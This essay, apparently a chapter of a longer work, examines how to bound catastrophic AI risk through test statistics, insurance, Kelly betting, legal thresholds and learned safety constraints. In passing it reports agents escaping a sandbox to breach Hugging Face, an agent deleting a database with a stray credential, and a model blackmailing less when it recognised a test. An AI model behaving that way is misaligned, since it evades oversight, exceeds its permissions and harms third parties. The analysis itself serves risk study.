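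A flaw rate of one in 1,000 may be too low for scientific work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on getting it right.

The other number, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, is much harder to estimate, and most of the dispute about any particular case is over this number. Bethe thought a bomb could not plausibly reach the conditions for a fire, so a mistake in LA-602 would hardly have raised his estimate. Someone who thought the calculation was the only reason to believe the test was safe would have needed a much higher estimate.

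Physicists faced a similar question about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator on Long Island that some people feared could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One safety analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps, and if each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%.

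The analysis was flawed because it treated the survival of planets and stars as evidence that such collisions are safe, but nobody can observe that their own planet has been destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected bound, below one in a trillion a year, was even lower than the original, though it depends on a complicated model of how planets form.

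To guard against a flawed argument, Ord and colleagues favour using several independent ones. If three arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a billion. The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that any which didn't would be unlikely to shed their electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or, if they grew faster, would already have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see. LA-602 also gave three arguments, based on radiation loss, the bomb's limited energy and Compton scattering, but one small group worked out all three, so a shared error could have affected more than one.

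Some critics object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a known mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. They accept that their own argument could be wrong, but even a 10% chance that it is right raises the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

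### What a million clean runs can show

Engineers can run an AI agent many times before they release it, which the physicists at Trinity couldn't do with their bomb. If the chance of catastrophe is p per run and the runs are independent, the chance of a million runs without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^1,000,000, which is 5% when p is about three in a million. So after a million such runs, the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about three in a million, which is coincidentally the same as Compton's figure.

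This bound is small for a single run, but if customers then start ten million runs a day, it allows up to 30 catastrophes a day. To lower the bound to one a year at that level of use, the testers would need about 11 billion runs without a catastrophe, as many as customers would make in three years.

The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. Kent warns against confusing the two, but also against treating a low bound as proof of safety. The bound for the Long Island accelerator was two in a billion per year, or two in 100 million over its planned ten years. The physicists who derived it wrote that the machine would be safe to run for 500 million years, but over that period the bound allows a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Even over the planned ten years, it allows 120 expected deaths.

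These sums assume that test runs are a fair sample of real use, and there are several reasons to doubt it:

- **Repeated scenarios.** A million runs may consist of 1,000 scenarios tried 1,000 times each. If the danger depends on the scenario, the testers have 1,000 independent observations, and up to three scenarios in 1,000 could still be dangerous.
- **Missing circumstances.** The agent that deleted the PocketOS database found a forgotten credential in an unrelated file. A tidy test environment wouldn't have contained one.
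- **Recognised tests.** Models sometimes notice that a situation is artificial, and Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far less often when it stated that it was in a test.
- **New versions.** A developer who changes the model, its tools or its instructions can't be sure that the old record still applies.

The formula from Ord and colleagues can be used to calculate how much such doubts add to the expected rate of catastrophe. Suppose there is a one-in-100 chance that the tests missed some ordinary feature of real use, and that the rate of catastrophe is one in 10,000 if they did. That adds one in a million to the expected rate, or an expected ten catastrophes a day. Another billion clean runs of the same tests wouldn't remove this added risk, so the testers would have to change the tests.

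Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes Anthropic's disclosure to investors that models had been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions".

### How insurers have dealt with AI

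Insurers price rare losses using long records of similar losses, but AI agents have hardly any such record. Insurers responded in two different ways in 2025 and 2026.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their ordinary policies. PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* reports that Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of the technology. AI Central's *The coverage gap* notes that AIG told regulators it had no plans to apply its exclusions yet.

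In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. Bloomberg Law reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by the middle of the year. A filing allows an insurer to exclude AI but doesn't require it to, so a filing doesn't necessarily mean that customers have lost cover.

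Other insurers began to sell cover that names AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that leading cyber insurers added clauses confirming that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure. The British insurer CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September, according to McGee's *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (2026). The American firm Cowbell announced a policy for small businesses that use AI agents, on sale from January 2027. It covers agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

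Most AI risk falls between these two groups. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of the AI risk insurers carry is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story from October 2026. Customers learn whether they are covered only when they make a claim.

Cyber policies usually assume an intruder, but PocketOS lost its database when its own agent used a valid credential, so Infosecurity Magazine thinks such a policy might not pay. In the Hugging Face attack, the victim probably had a better claim than the company whose agents attacked it. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a London law firm, explains that typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever the intruder is. The operator's own cyber policy may not cover its liability to the victim,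 and its professional liability cover generally requires a wrongful act by the operator. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) describes companies struggling with whether an autonomous system counts as an attacker and who is liable for what it does.

The largest difficulty for insurers is that many customers rely on the same few models. If 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss, and the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and exceeds $130 million less than once in 200 years. If all 10,000 instead use one model that fails for everybody at once in one year out of 100, the average is still $100 million a year, but the bad year costs $10 billion. Under a rule like Solvency II, which allows insolvency once in 200 years, the insurer would need to hold roughly $10 billion. An Aon executive told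 the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error.

Lundberg's formula for an insurer's ruin assumes that claims arrive separately and that very large ones are rare. When insurers doubt these assumptions, they limit how much they will cover. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

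An insurance limit caps the insurer's loss but not the harm. Anyone who suffers more than the limit has to recover the rest from the developer, if the developer can pay. Anthropic warns in its filing for a stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Some people in the industry have asked the American government to cover the largest losses.

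Insurers also often set their terms by testing the model in simulations, so they face all the problems of clean test runs. Unlike the physicists at Trinity, though, they receive small claims every month, and if a pricing model predicts too few of them, the insurer can see that it is wrong before a large claim comes. Ord and colleagues recommend the same check whenever an estimate of a catastrophe's risk also predicts smaller, more common accidents.

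### Staking the whole world

An insurer can refuse a risk it can't price. In *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks when a civilisation should do the same. He begins with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s pushed the world towards fossil fuels and so made climate change worse. Alexander agrees and thinks people have been too cautious about most technologies, but he argues that AI is different.

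A gambler who stakes everything on each flip of a favourable coin will almost certainly end up broke. Alexander concludes from this that nobody should bet everything at once, even on a very good bet.

Most technologies put only part of the world at stake. Society recovers from the damage done by a bad one, such as leaded petrol, and the gains from the good ones outweigh it. But "pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is betting 100%". If we took ten gambles like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, a few people would probably die and everyone else would be better off. With ten gambles like AI at the same odds, the chance that anyone survives would be 1 in 1,024.

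Those odds are only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on them. If each of the ten gambles had a 1% chance of destroying the world, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving all of them. At 10% each, it would have a 35% chance. Many people who disagree with Alexander's conclusion dispute the probability.

Alexander's argument also departs from the Kelly criterion, which would rule out any chance of extinction, however small. He accepts that the first vaccination carried a minute risk of a pathogen that would kill everyone, but he doesn't think people should have refused it. He also finds the prospect of a world that never tries to build AI "pretty depressing". He takes from betting theory the idea that a repeated risk of total loss compounds. The theory can't recommend a partial stake for a risk like this, because the only options are to stake nothing or everything.

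### Can AI research proceed by degrees?

A reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that Kelly's rule favours AI research, because the research consists of many separate projects, from a chess program to a chatbot, rather than a single decision. The reader argued that each project is a small bet, and that society should bet more when the projects go well and less when they don't.

This is how the company in the section on PocketOS released its software updates. It works when a fault shows up at a small scale and the damage there is bearable, as with false statements by chatbots or an agent that deletes files. Alexander worries about an AI that pretends to work well until it can cause the most damage. With such an AI, nine successful small projects would be almost no evidence about the tenth, so raising the stakes after each success would be the wrong response.

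A developer can choose how much to put at risk at a time, and the Hugging Face break-in was a warning that came early enough for people to respond. How well incremental research protects people depends on whether dangerous systems reliably give such warnings, and nobody can establish that from small bets alone.

### The risk of abstaining

Other readers objected that refusing to build a technology also risks everything. A gambler can leave the casino, but a country that stops its own AI research doesn't stop anyone else's, and humanity faces the risk of nuclear war and engineered diseases either way. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes a related argument. Many dangers recur each year that humanity stays at a given level of technology, so faster progress shortens the exposure to them. As people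 get richer, they also gain less from extra consumption and are willing to spend more on safety, so the yearly risk eventually falls.

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that something other than AI destroys the world. Over a century, that risk comes to 9.5%. If AI would remove this danger completely, taking a single 5% risk to build it would be better than going without it for 100 years.

By the same figures, waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of risk from other causes, so a delay is worthwhile if ten years of safety research would cut the risk of building AI from 5% to less than 4%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's point about exposure applies only to dangers that grow with time. If the danger comes from the step to a new technology, moving faster doesn't reduce it, and may increase it if people have less time to check for problems.

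*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how the public should assess risks with no record, treats doing nothing as one option among several. People therefore have to compare the options using whatever rough probabilities experts can give, even with no statistics behind them. The paper argues that the probabilities people have claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny, in reply to the complaint that this approach could let tiny probabilities block any project.

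### How bad is losing everything?

The Kelly criterion gives ruin a value of minus infinity. Economists who study risks to life usually give death a value of zero and a year of life a positive value, so a large enough gain can justify some risk of death. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) applies this approach to AI.

In his simplest example, AI raises living standards by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society can stop after any number of years T and keep what it has gained. With logarithmic utility, a year of life today is worth 6 units, and the units rise with the logarithm of consumption. The expected value of stopping after T years is the chance of survival times the value of life at that point:

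e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

This is greatest when 0.1 = 0.01 × (6 + 0.1T), which gives T = 40. By then people are about 55 times richer, and the chance that everyone has died is 33%. Kelly's rule and Jones's example use the same logarithm, but Kelly's rule forbids any risk of extinction and Jones's example accepts a one-in-three chance, only because they assign different values to losing everything.

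The result also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones measures this with a number γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility.

| γ | Years of AI growth | Rise in living standards | Chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When γ is 2 or more, people who are already comfortable gain too little from extra wealth to risk their lives for long. But Jones finds that they would accept much larger risks if AI made lives much longer, because they value extra years of life far more than extra consumption.

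None of this identifies the right value of γ or shows that one formula should apply to everyone. An 80-year-old and a child would answer differently, as would people who care a great deal about future generations.

### Which assumptions hold for a risk nobody has run

An insurer that caps each policy, and avoids selling too many that could lead to claims at the same time, has turned an AI risk back into a bankroll problem. Its wealth is a single number, premiums make up for claims, and the insurer itself bears the loss if it is ruined. Only the odds remain unknown, and keeping the exposure to any single failure well below the reserve still works without them, as long as the insurer knows which failures are connected.

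The financial ruin analogy fits the 1945 bomb test and a world-ending AI much less well. No gain makes up for extinction, nobody can learn the odds by repetition, and no instrument measures how close the world has come. The people who make the decision would die with everyone else, who have no say in it. The ruin barrier is easy to define, and in 1946 three physicists calculated a safety factor for how far below it their bombs would stay, but nobody has an equivalent for AI.

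## Who decides what counts as a catastrophe: laws, company thresholds and learned constraints

Anyone would have called a bomb that burned off the atmosphere a catastrophe, but smaller disasters need a written definition. Lawmakers and AI companies have produced several since 2023, and the minimum number of people hurt that they require ranges from one to thousands.

### One invented attack under several definitions

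Suppose an AI agent, built on one of the most powerful models and working without supervision, attacks the computers that run a city's water supply. Sixty people suffer serious injuries, nobody dies, and property damage comes to $900 million.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Either is enough, but the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

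- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally used a different threshold. When the governor signed it in December 2025, it applied to "critical harm", which *Guide to the RAISE Act* defines as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damages. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), she signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 to bring the act closer to California's law. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the whole article. The act now uses California's term, "catastrophic risk",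 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Its definition also follows California's.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, relies on the EU AI Act's description of systemic risk rather than a numerical threshold. The Act describes a systemic risk as one with a significant impact on the EU market, for example through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Companies that sign the code must always assess four such risks. They must also report serious incidents, which under the Act include any that cause one person's death or serious injury.

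OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) is the company's policy for deciding which dangerous capabilities to watch. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

| Text | People killed or seriously hurt | Money | Causes covered | Does the attack count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 | or more than $1 billion in property | Weapons of mass destruction; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; evading control | Yes |
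| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 | 100 or more | or at least $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction; crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | or more than $1 billion in property | As in California | Yes |
| EU code of practice | No number | No number | Weapons of mass destruction; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; other systemic risks | Yes, as a serious incident |
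| OpenAI Preparedness Framework | Thousands | or hundreds of billions in economic damage | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | No |

Under California's law, the attack counts as a catastrophe only because of the injuries. If ten fewer people had been hurt, it would not qualify, despite the $900 million in damage. Fifty deaths together with exactly $1 billion in damage would not qualify either, but 51 serious injuries with no damage would. Joining the two thresholds with "or" lets lawmakers avoid putting a price on a life, but it ranks harms in an order that few people would defend.

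The same attack would have gone from below New York's threshold to above it between December and March, though nobody had learned anything new about harm from AI. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state wanted to match California, and that the same amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Although OpenAI's answer is "no", it says that its safety work also covers smaller harms and that it set a high bar so that the worst risks get the most attention. Its framework identifies capabilities worth testing, and includes cybersecurity because much larger attacks are possible. In May 2026 the company published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose definition of systemic risk uses California's phrase about foreseeable and material risks. OpenAI (2026) describes this policy as an account of how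 its practices fit the new laws, while the older framework remains the foundation for its own decisions.

### Harms outside the definitions

Suppose an agent running a chemical plant misreads a sensor and releases a gas that kills 500 people. The accident probably falls outside California's definition, because the agent did not make a weapon, commit murder or evade anyone's control. In Europe it would count as a serious incident.

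California's requirement of a single incident leaves out harms that add up across separate incidents. If a chatbot contributed to one suicide a week, 52 people would die in a year without any incident meeting the law's threshold. A gambler's bankroll reflects every earlier loss, but the statute counts each incident separately. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could easily find elsewhere.

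A company can also take a harm off its list. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would no longer test models for persuasion and manipulation before release. At the time, some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft of the EU code had made tests for disinformation voluntary. The final code lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that signatories must assess. Critics also objected to a provision in OpenAI's framework that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In the gambling model, the ruin barrier doesn't depend on how much other gamblers bet.

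According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger a capability poses must be severe, plausible, measurable, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A danger that nobody knows how to measure therefore does not meet the criteria, however severe it is.

None of the texts sets a threshold for harm that builds up slowly from lawful behaviour, such as doctors losing skills they have handed over to software or people gradually ceasing to trust anything they read. Lawyers could argue that the EU's phrase about society as a whole covers such harms, but it doesn't specify how much harm is too much. The unpaid refunds and invented quotes in Vending-Bench would also fall below every numerical threshold.

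### From a definition to an agent's cost function

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and to test new models against them. An agent choosing its next action can't directly use a definition of catastrophe based on injuries, because it can't count injuries that haven't happened yet. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer has to supply a cost for each step and a limit on the total. The cost is easy to write down if the only danger is a collision. It is much harder for a car that can also change lanes aggressively or overtake at a bad moment, especially since passengers may disagree about what is aggressive.

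Researchers have therefore tried to learn the cost from people's judgements. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, assume that the limit is known and infer only the cost:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and a program selects the runs that contain enough unfamiliar situations.
2. An evaluator watches each selected run in segments and marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it.
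3. The program gives every moment in a segment the segment's label and trains a classifier on these labels.
4. The agent trains with a cost of 1 for each moment the classifier calls unsafe, then collects new runs.

The third step mislabels many moments, because most of what happens before a crash is harmless. The errors shrink when the same harmless moments also appear in safe segments. If a situation appears g times in safe segments and b times in unsafe ones, the best estimate that it is safe is

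p = g / (g + b)

and the program treats it as unsafe when p is below one half. Driving on a straight road might appear 300 times in safe segments and 100 times in unsafe ones, which gives 0.75 and the right answer. Waiting at a dangerous junction might appear 40 times in safe segments and 60 times in unsafe ones, so the program wrongly treats waiting as unsafe. A truly unsafe situation never appears in a safe segment, so its p is zero. Chirra and colleagues prove that the errors therefore run only towards caution, and a policy that stays within the limit on the learned cost also stays within it on the true cost.

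The proof requires that the evaluator never makes a mistake and that every situation appears in the labelled data. If a situation never appears, g and b are both zero and p is undefined. A neural network will still produce a number for that situation, as the football agents' programs did for Luton.

In 7 of 11 simulated tasks, the method earned at least about 80% as much reward as the best run of an algorithm that was given the true cost. A script with access to the true cost, not a person, supplied the labels, and it had to label every step in the driving tasks and the tasks with small obstacles.

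### Inferring the limit as well

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, infer both the cost and the limit. An evaluator compares two runs, chooses the safer one, and also marks each as safe or unsafe. The usual way to turn such choices into costs is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking competitors:

P(run 1 is judged safer) = 1 / (1 + e^(C₁ − C₂))

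where C₁ and C₂ are the total costs of the two runs. If run 2 costs one point more, evaluators pick run 1 about 73% of the time. The program adjusts its costs until the formula fits the evaluators' choices. It fixes the limit at zero, so safe runs should come out at or below zero and unsafe ones above it.

The limit applies to the average cost, which a ranking of runs doesn't determine. Suppose nine runs have a cost of 5 each and a tenth has a cost of 100, with a true limit of 10. The average is 14.5, so the policy is unsafe. A model that gave the tenth run a cost of 30 would still rank and label all ten runs correctly, but its average would be 7.5 and the policy would pass. True costs in these tasks do have such extremes, because one collision often leads to several more.

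Li, Ruan and Geng address this problem with a margin they call a dead zone. The program pushes the cost of every unsafe run above a positive number instead of just above zero, which raises the average cost. During training it adjusts the margin so that the share of runs it predicts to be unsafe matches the share the evaluator marked unsafe.

With the dead zone, the average true cost stayed below the limit in all six robot tasks, while the standard method exceeded it in five. In the hardest task, where the robot has to press the right button among moving obstacles, the limit was 40. The standard method's true cost was 50.8 and the new method's was 37.5, even though the standard method judged slightly more runs correctly (82% versus 80%). The share of correct judgements is a poor guide to whether the agent will be safe.

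A program that knew the true cost supplied the 20,000 labels for each robot and driving task. Of these, 18,000 were collected in advance from runs of an agent that had also trained on the true cost. Real evaluators get tired and disagree with each other, and Li, Ruan and Geng acknowledge that their method assumes feedback without noise or inconsistency. They did use people's judgements in a small test with a language model. An AI judge rated answers from their method as more harmless than those from a baseline 82% of the time, compared with 77% for the earlier method against the same baseline.

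### Turning a written rule into code

Both methods need examples of unsafe behaviour. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline with Limited Violation Data*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) start from recordings with the violations removed, like those of a robot that someone always stopped just before it hit anything. They replace the missing examples with a rule written in ordinary English.

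A language model receives the rule, a description of the robot's sensors, and an instruction to be somewhat stricter than the rule. It writes a short program that marks each situation safe or unsafe. The researchers check the program on up to 100 recorded violations kept back for this purpose, and it must catch them all. It must also mark between 10% and 30% of the safe recordings as unsafe, to leave a margin. If the program fails either check, the language model gets the result and tries again.

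A second program, trained on the safe recordings, then simulates what could happen next from each recorded situation. This shows the agent which situations are still safe but can no longer be kept safe, such as when a robot is moving too fast to stop before a wall.

In one task, the rule made it unsafe to come within 0.3 metres of a hazard. The language model's first program used that distance and flagged only 2% of the safe recordings as unsafe. Its second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40%. The third and final version used 0.45 metres, so the agent learned a barrier 50% farther from the hazard than the written one. That distance came from a quota of false alarms that the researchers had chosen.

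Another rule barred a walking robot from exceeding a certain speed. The sensors reported the speed only at the end of each step, so a program that applied the rule exactly as written could still miss violations during a step.

Xue and colleagues added their method to three existing algorithms and tested them on 17 tasks. The algorithms were safe on 0, 1 and 2 tasks without the method, and on 15, 12 and 8 with it. A task counted as safe if the average cost per run was at most 10, although the stated aim was zero. The best combination's average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 is the lowest reward in the recordings and 1 is the highest. In one task, a variant had no violations and a reward of 0.00. DeepSeek R1's programs led to more violations than those from OpenAI's o4-mini or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

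### Harms that no example shows

A harm that is rare enough will probably be missing from the labels. If it occurs in one run out of 100,000, an evaluator who watches 20,000 runs has about an 18% chance of seeing it. More careful evaluators wouldn't help, because the harm usually doesn't occur in the runs they watch.

Written rules have an advantage here because people can describe a harm that has never occurred, as Teller did with the burning atmosphere. A language model can turn that description into code. But Xue and colleagues found that safety got worse when they skipped the checks against recorded data. No such data exist for a harm that has never occurred, so the method can still produce code for it but can't run the checks that made the code reliable.

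A rule also covers only the harms its writer thought of. If it lists hazards and pillars but not people, the program will not count a collision with a person, and it will pass every check as long as no recording contains such a collision. The simulation can find new routes to the listed harms, but it can't add a harm to the list.

These methods make it easier to tell an agent what somebody already regards as unsafe, and they can reproduce that person's boundary between safe and unsafe quite accurately. Whoever supplies the labels or writes the rule still decides what counts as safe.

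### Insolvency is also a legal line

The comparison so far has made financial ruin seem more clear-cut than it is. A gambler is ruined at zero, but a company doesn't stop trading just because a number reaches zero. A court or a regulator has to decide that it is insolvent, and there is more than one legal test for that.

English law treats a company as unable to pay its debts if it can't pay them as they fall due, or if its liabilities exceed its assets. The two tests can give opposite answers. A company with a $10 million building, $6 million of debts and $50,000 in the bank passes the second test but fails the first if it owes $200,000 in wages today. In 2013, the UK Supreme Court declined to call a company named Eurosail insolvent, although its accounts showed more liabilities than assets, because many of its debts were not due until 2045 and too much could change by then.

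The value of assets can be uncertain as well. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's bonds were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, a gap nearly as large as its equity of about $16 billion. Accounting rules let the bank leave out this loss as long as it intended to hold the bonds until they matured. In March 2023, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

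Who is ruined also depends on the law. When the City of Glasgow Bank failed in 1878, its shareholders were liable for all its debts, and only 254 of the 1,819 remained solvent. Shareholders in a modern company lose at most what they invested, and its creditors bear any further losses.

Limited liability can make a bad bet attractive to a company's owners. Suppose a company has $10 million in assets and $8 million of debt, which leaves its owners $2 million. They can stake all the assets on a venture that has a 40% chance of doubling the money and otherwise loses it all. On average the company ends up with $8 million, a loss of $2 million. But the owners' expected share rises from $2 million to 0.4 × (20 − 8) = $4.8 million, while the creditors' falls from $8 million to $3.2 million. So even in finance, those who take a risk don't always bear the whole loss, which can encourage them to take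 too much risk. The same is true of a developer whose agents injure strangers.

Ruin in the real world is a legal construct. Every number in the gambler's ruin formula depends on rules about what to count and whose money is at stake, and lawmakers can change those rules.

But insolvency law has far more past cases to draw on. In recent years, more than 20,000 companies a year have become insolvent in England and Wales alone. In 1968 the economist Edward Altman compared 33 manufacturers that had gone bankrupt with 33 that hadn't, and combined five ratios from their accounts into a score. When calculated from accounts a year before the bankruptcies, the score classified 95% of the companies correctly. Learning a constraint from labelled runs is much the same exercise, except that Altman used real failures.

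Courts have also had time to fix the rules where they did harm. Directors can become personally liable if they let their company keep trading after they know it has no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvent liquidation. In 2022 the UK Supreme Court confirmed that directors must consider creditors' interests once insolvency is probable or close. Insolvency disputes are about amounts of money, so two sides who disagree about the value of a bond still measure it in the same unit.

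Almost no events have yet met any definition of an AI catastrophe, and some definitions are likely to cover more events than others. With luck, no event will ever meet a threshold of thousands of deaths, but some will meet lower thresholds. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which include any loss of control of a frontier model that causes an injury and some cases where a model deceives its developer without anyone being hurt. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York's law includes the same two categories.

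Even so, outsiders will learn less from these reports than from published court judgments. The Californian reports are exempt from public records requests, and from January 2027 the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary. The state will also review every year whether the law covers the right models and developers, but not the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

### What a written barrier supplies

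A written definition satisfies one of the seven assumptions, that the ruin barrier is known in advance, though legislators or the company itself can move that barrier. Most of the others still fail. Deaths and dollar losses have separate thresholds and aren't combined into one number, and nobody can know the total until the harm is done. Lives a model has saved don't offset the harm under any of the definitions. The odds remain unknown. The people in the invented city bear the injuries, while California caps penalties for breaking its rules at $1 million per violation. Stakes are divisible only to the extent that a developer chooses to release a model to a few users first.

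The financial rule that carries over is for a gambler who must stay above a barrier higher than zero and so applies the Kelly fraction only to the money above it. A learning agent without a bankroll can't use the fraction, but it can still keep a margin between itself and the limit. Xue and colleagues' robot learned to stay 0.45 metres from a hazard when the rule required 0.3. A developer can do the same by treating an incident with five injuries as a reason to stop, well before the harm meets the legal definition of a catastrophe.
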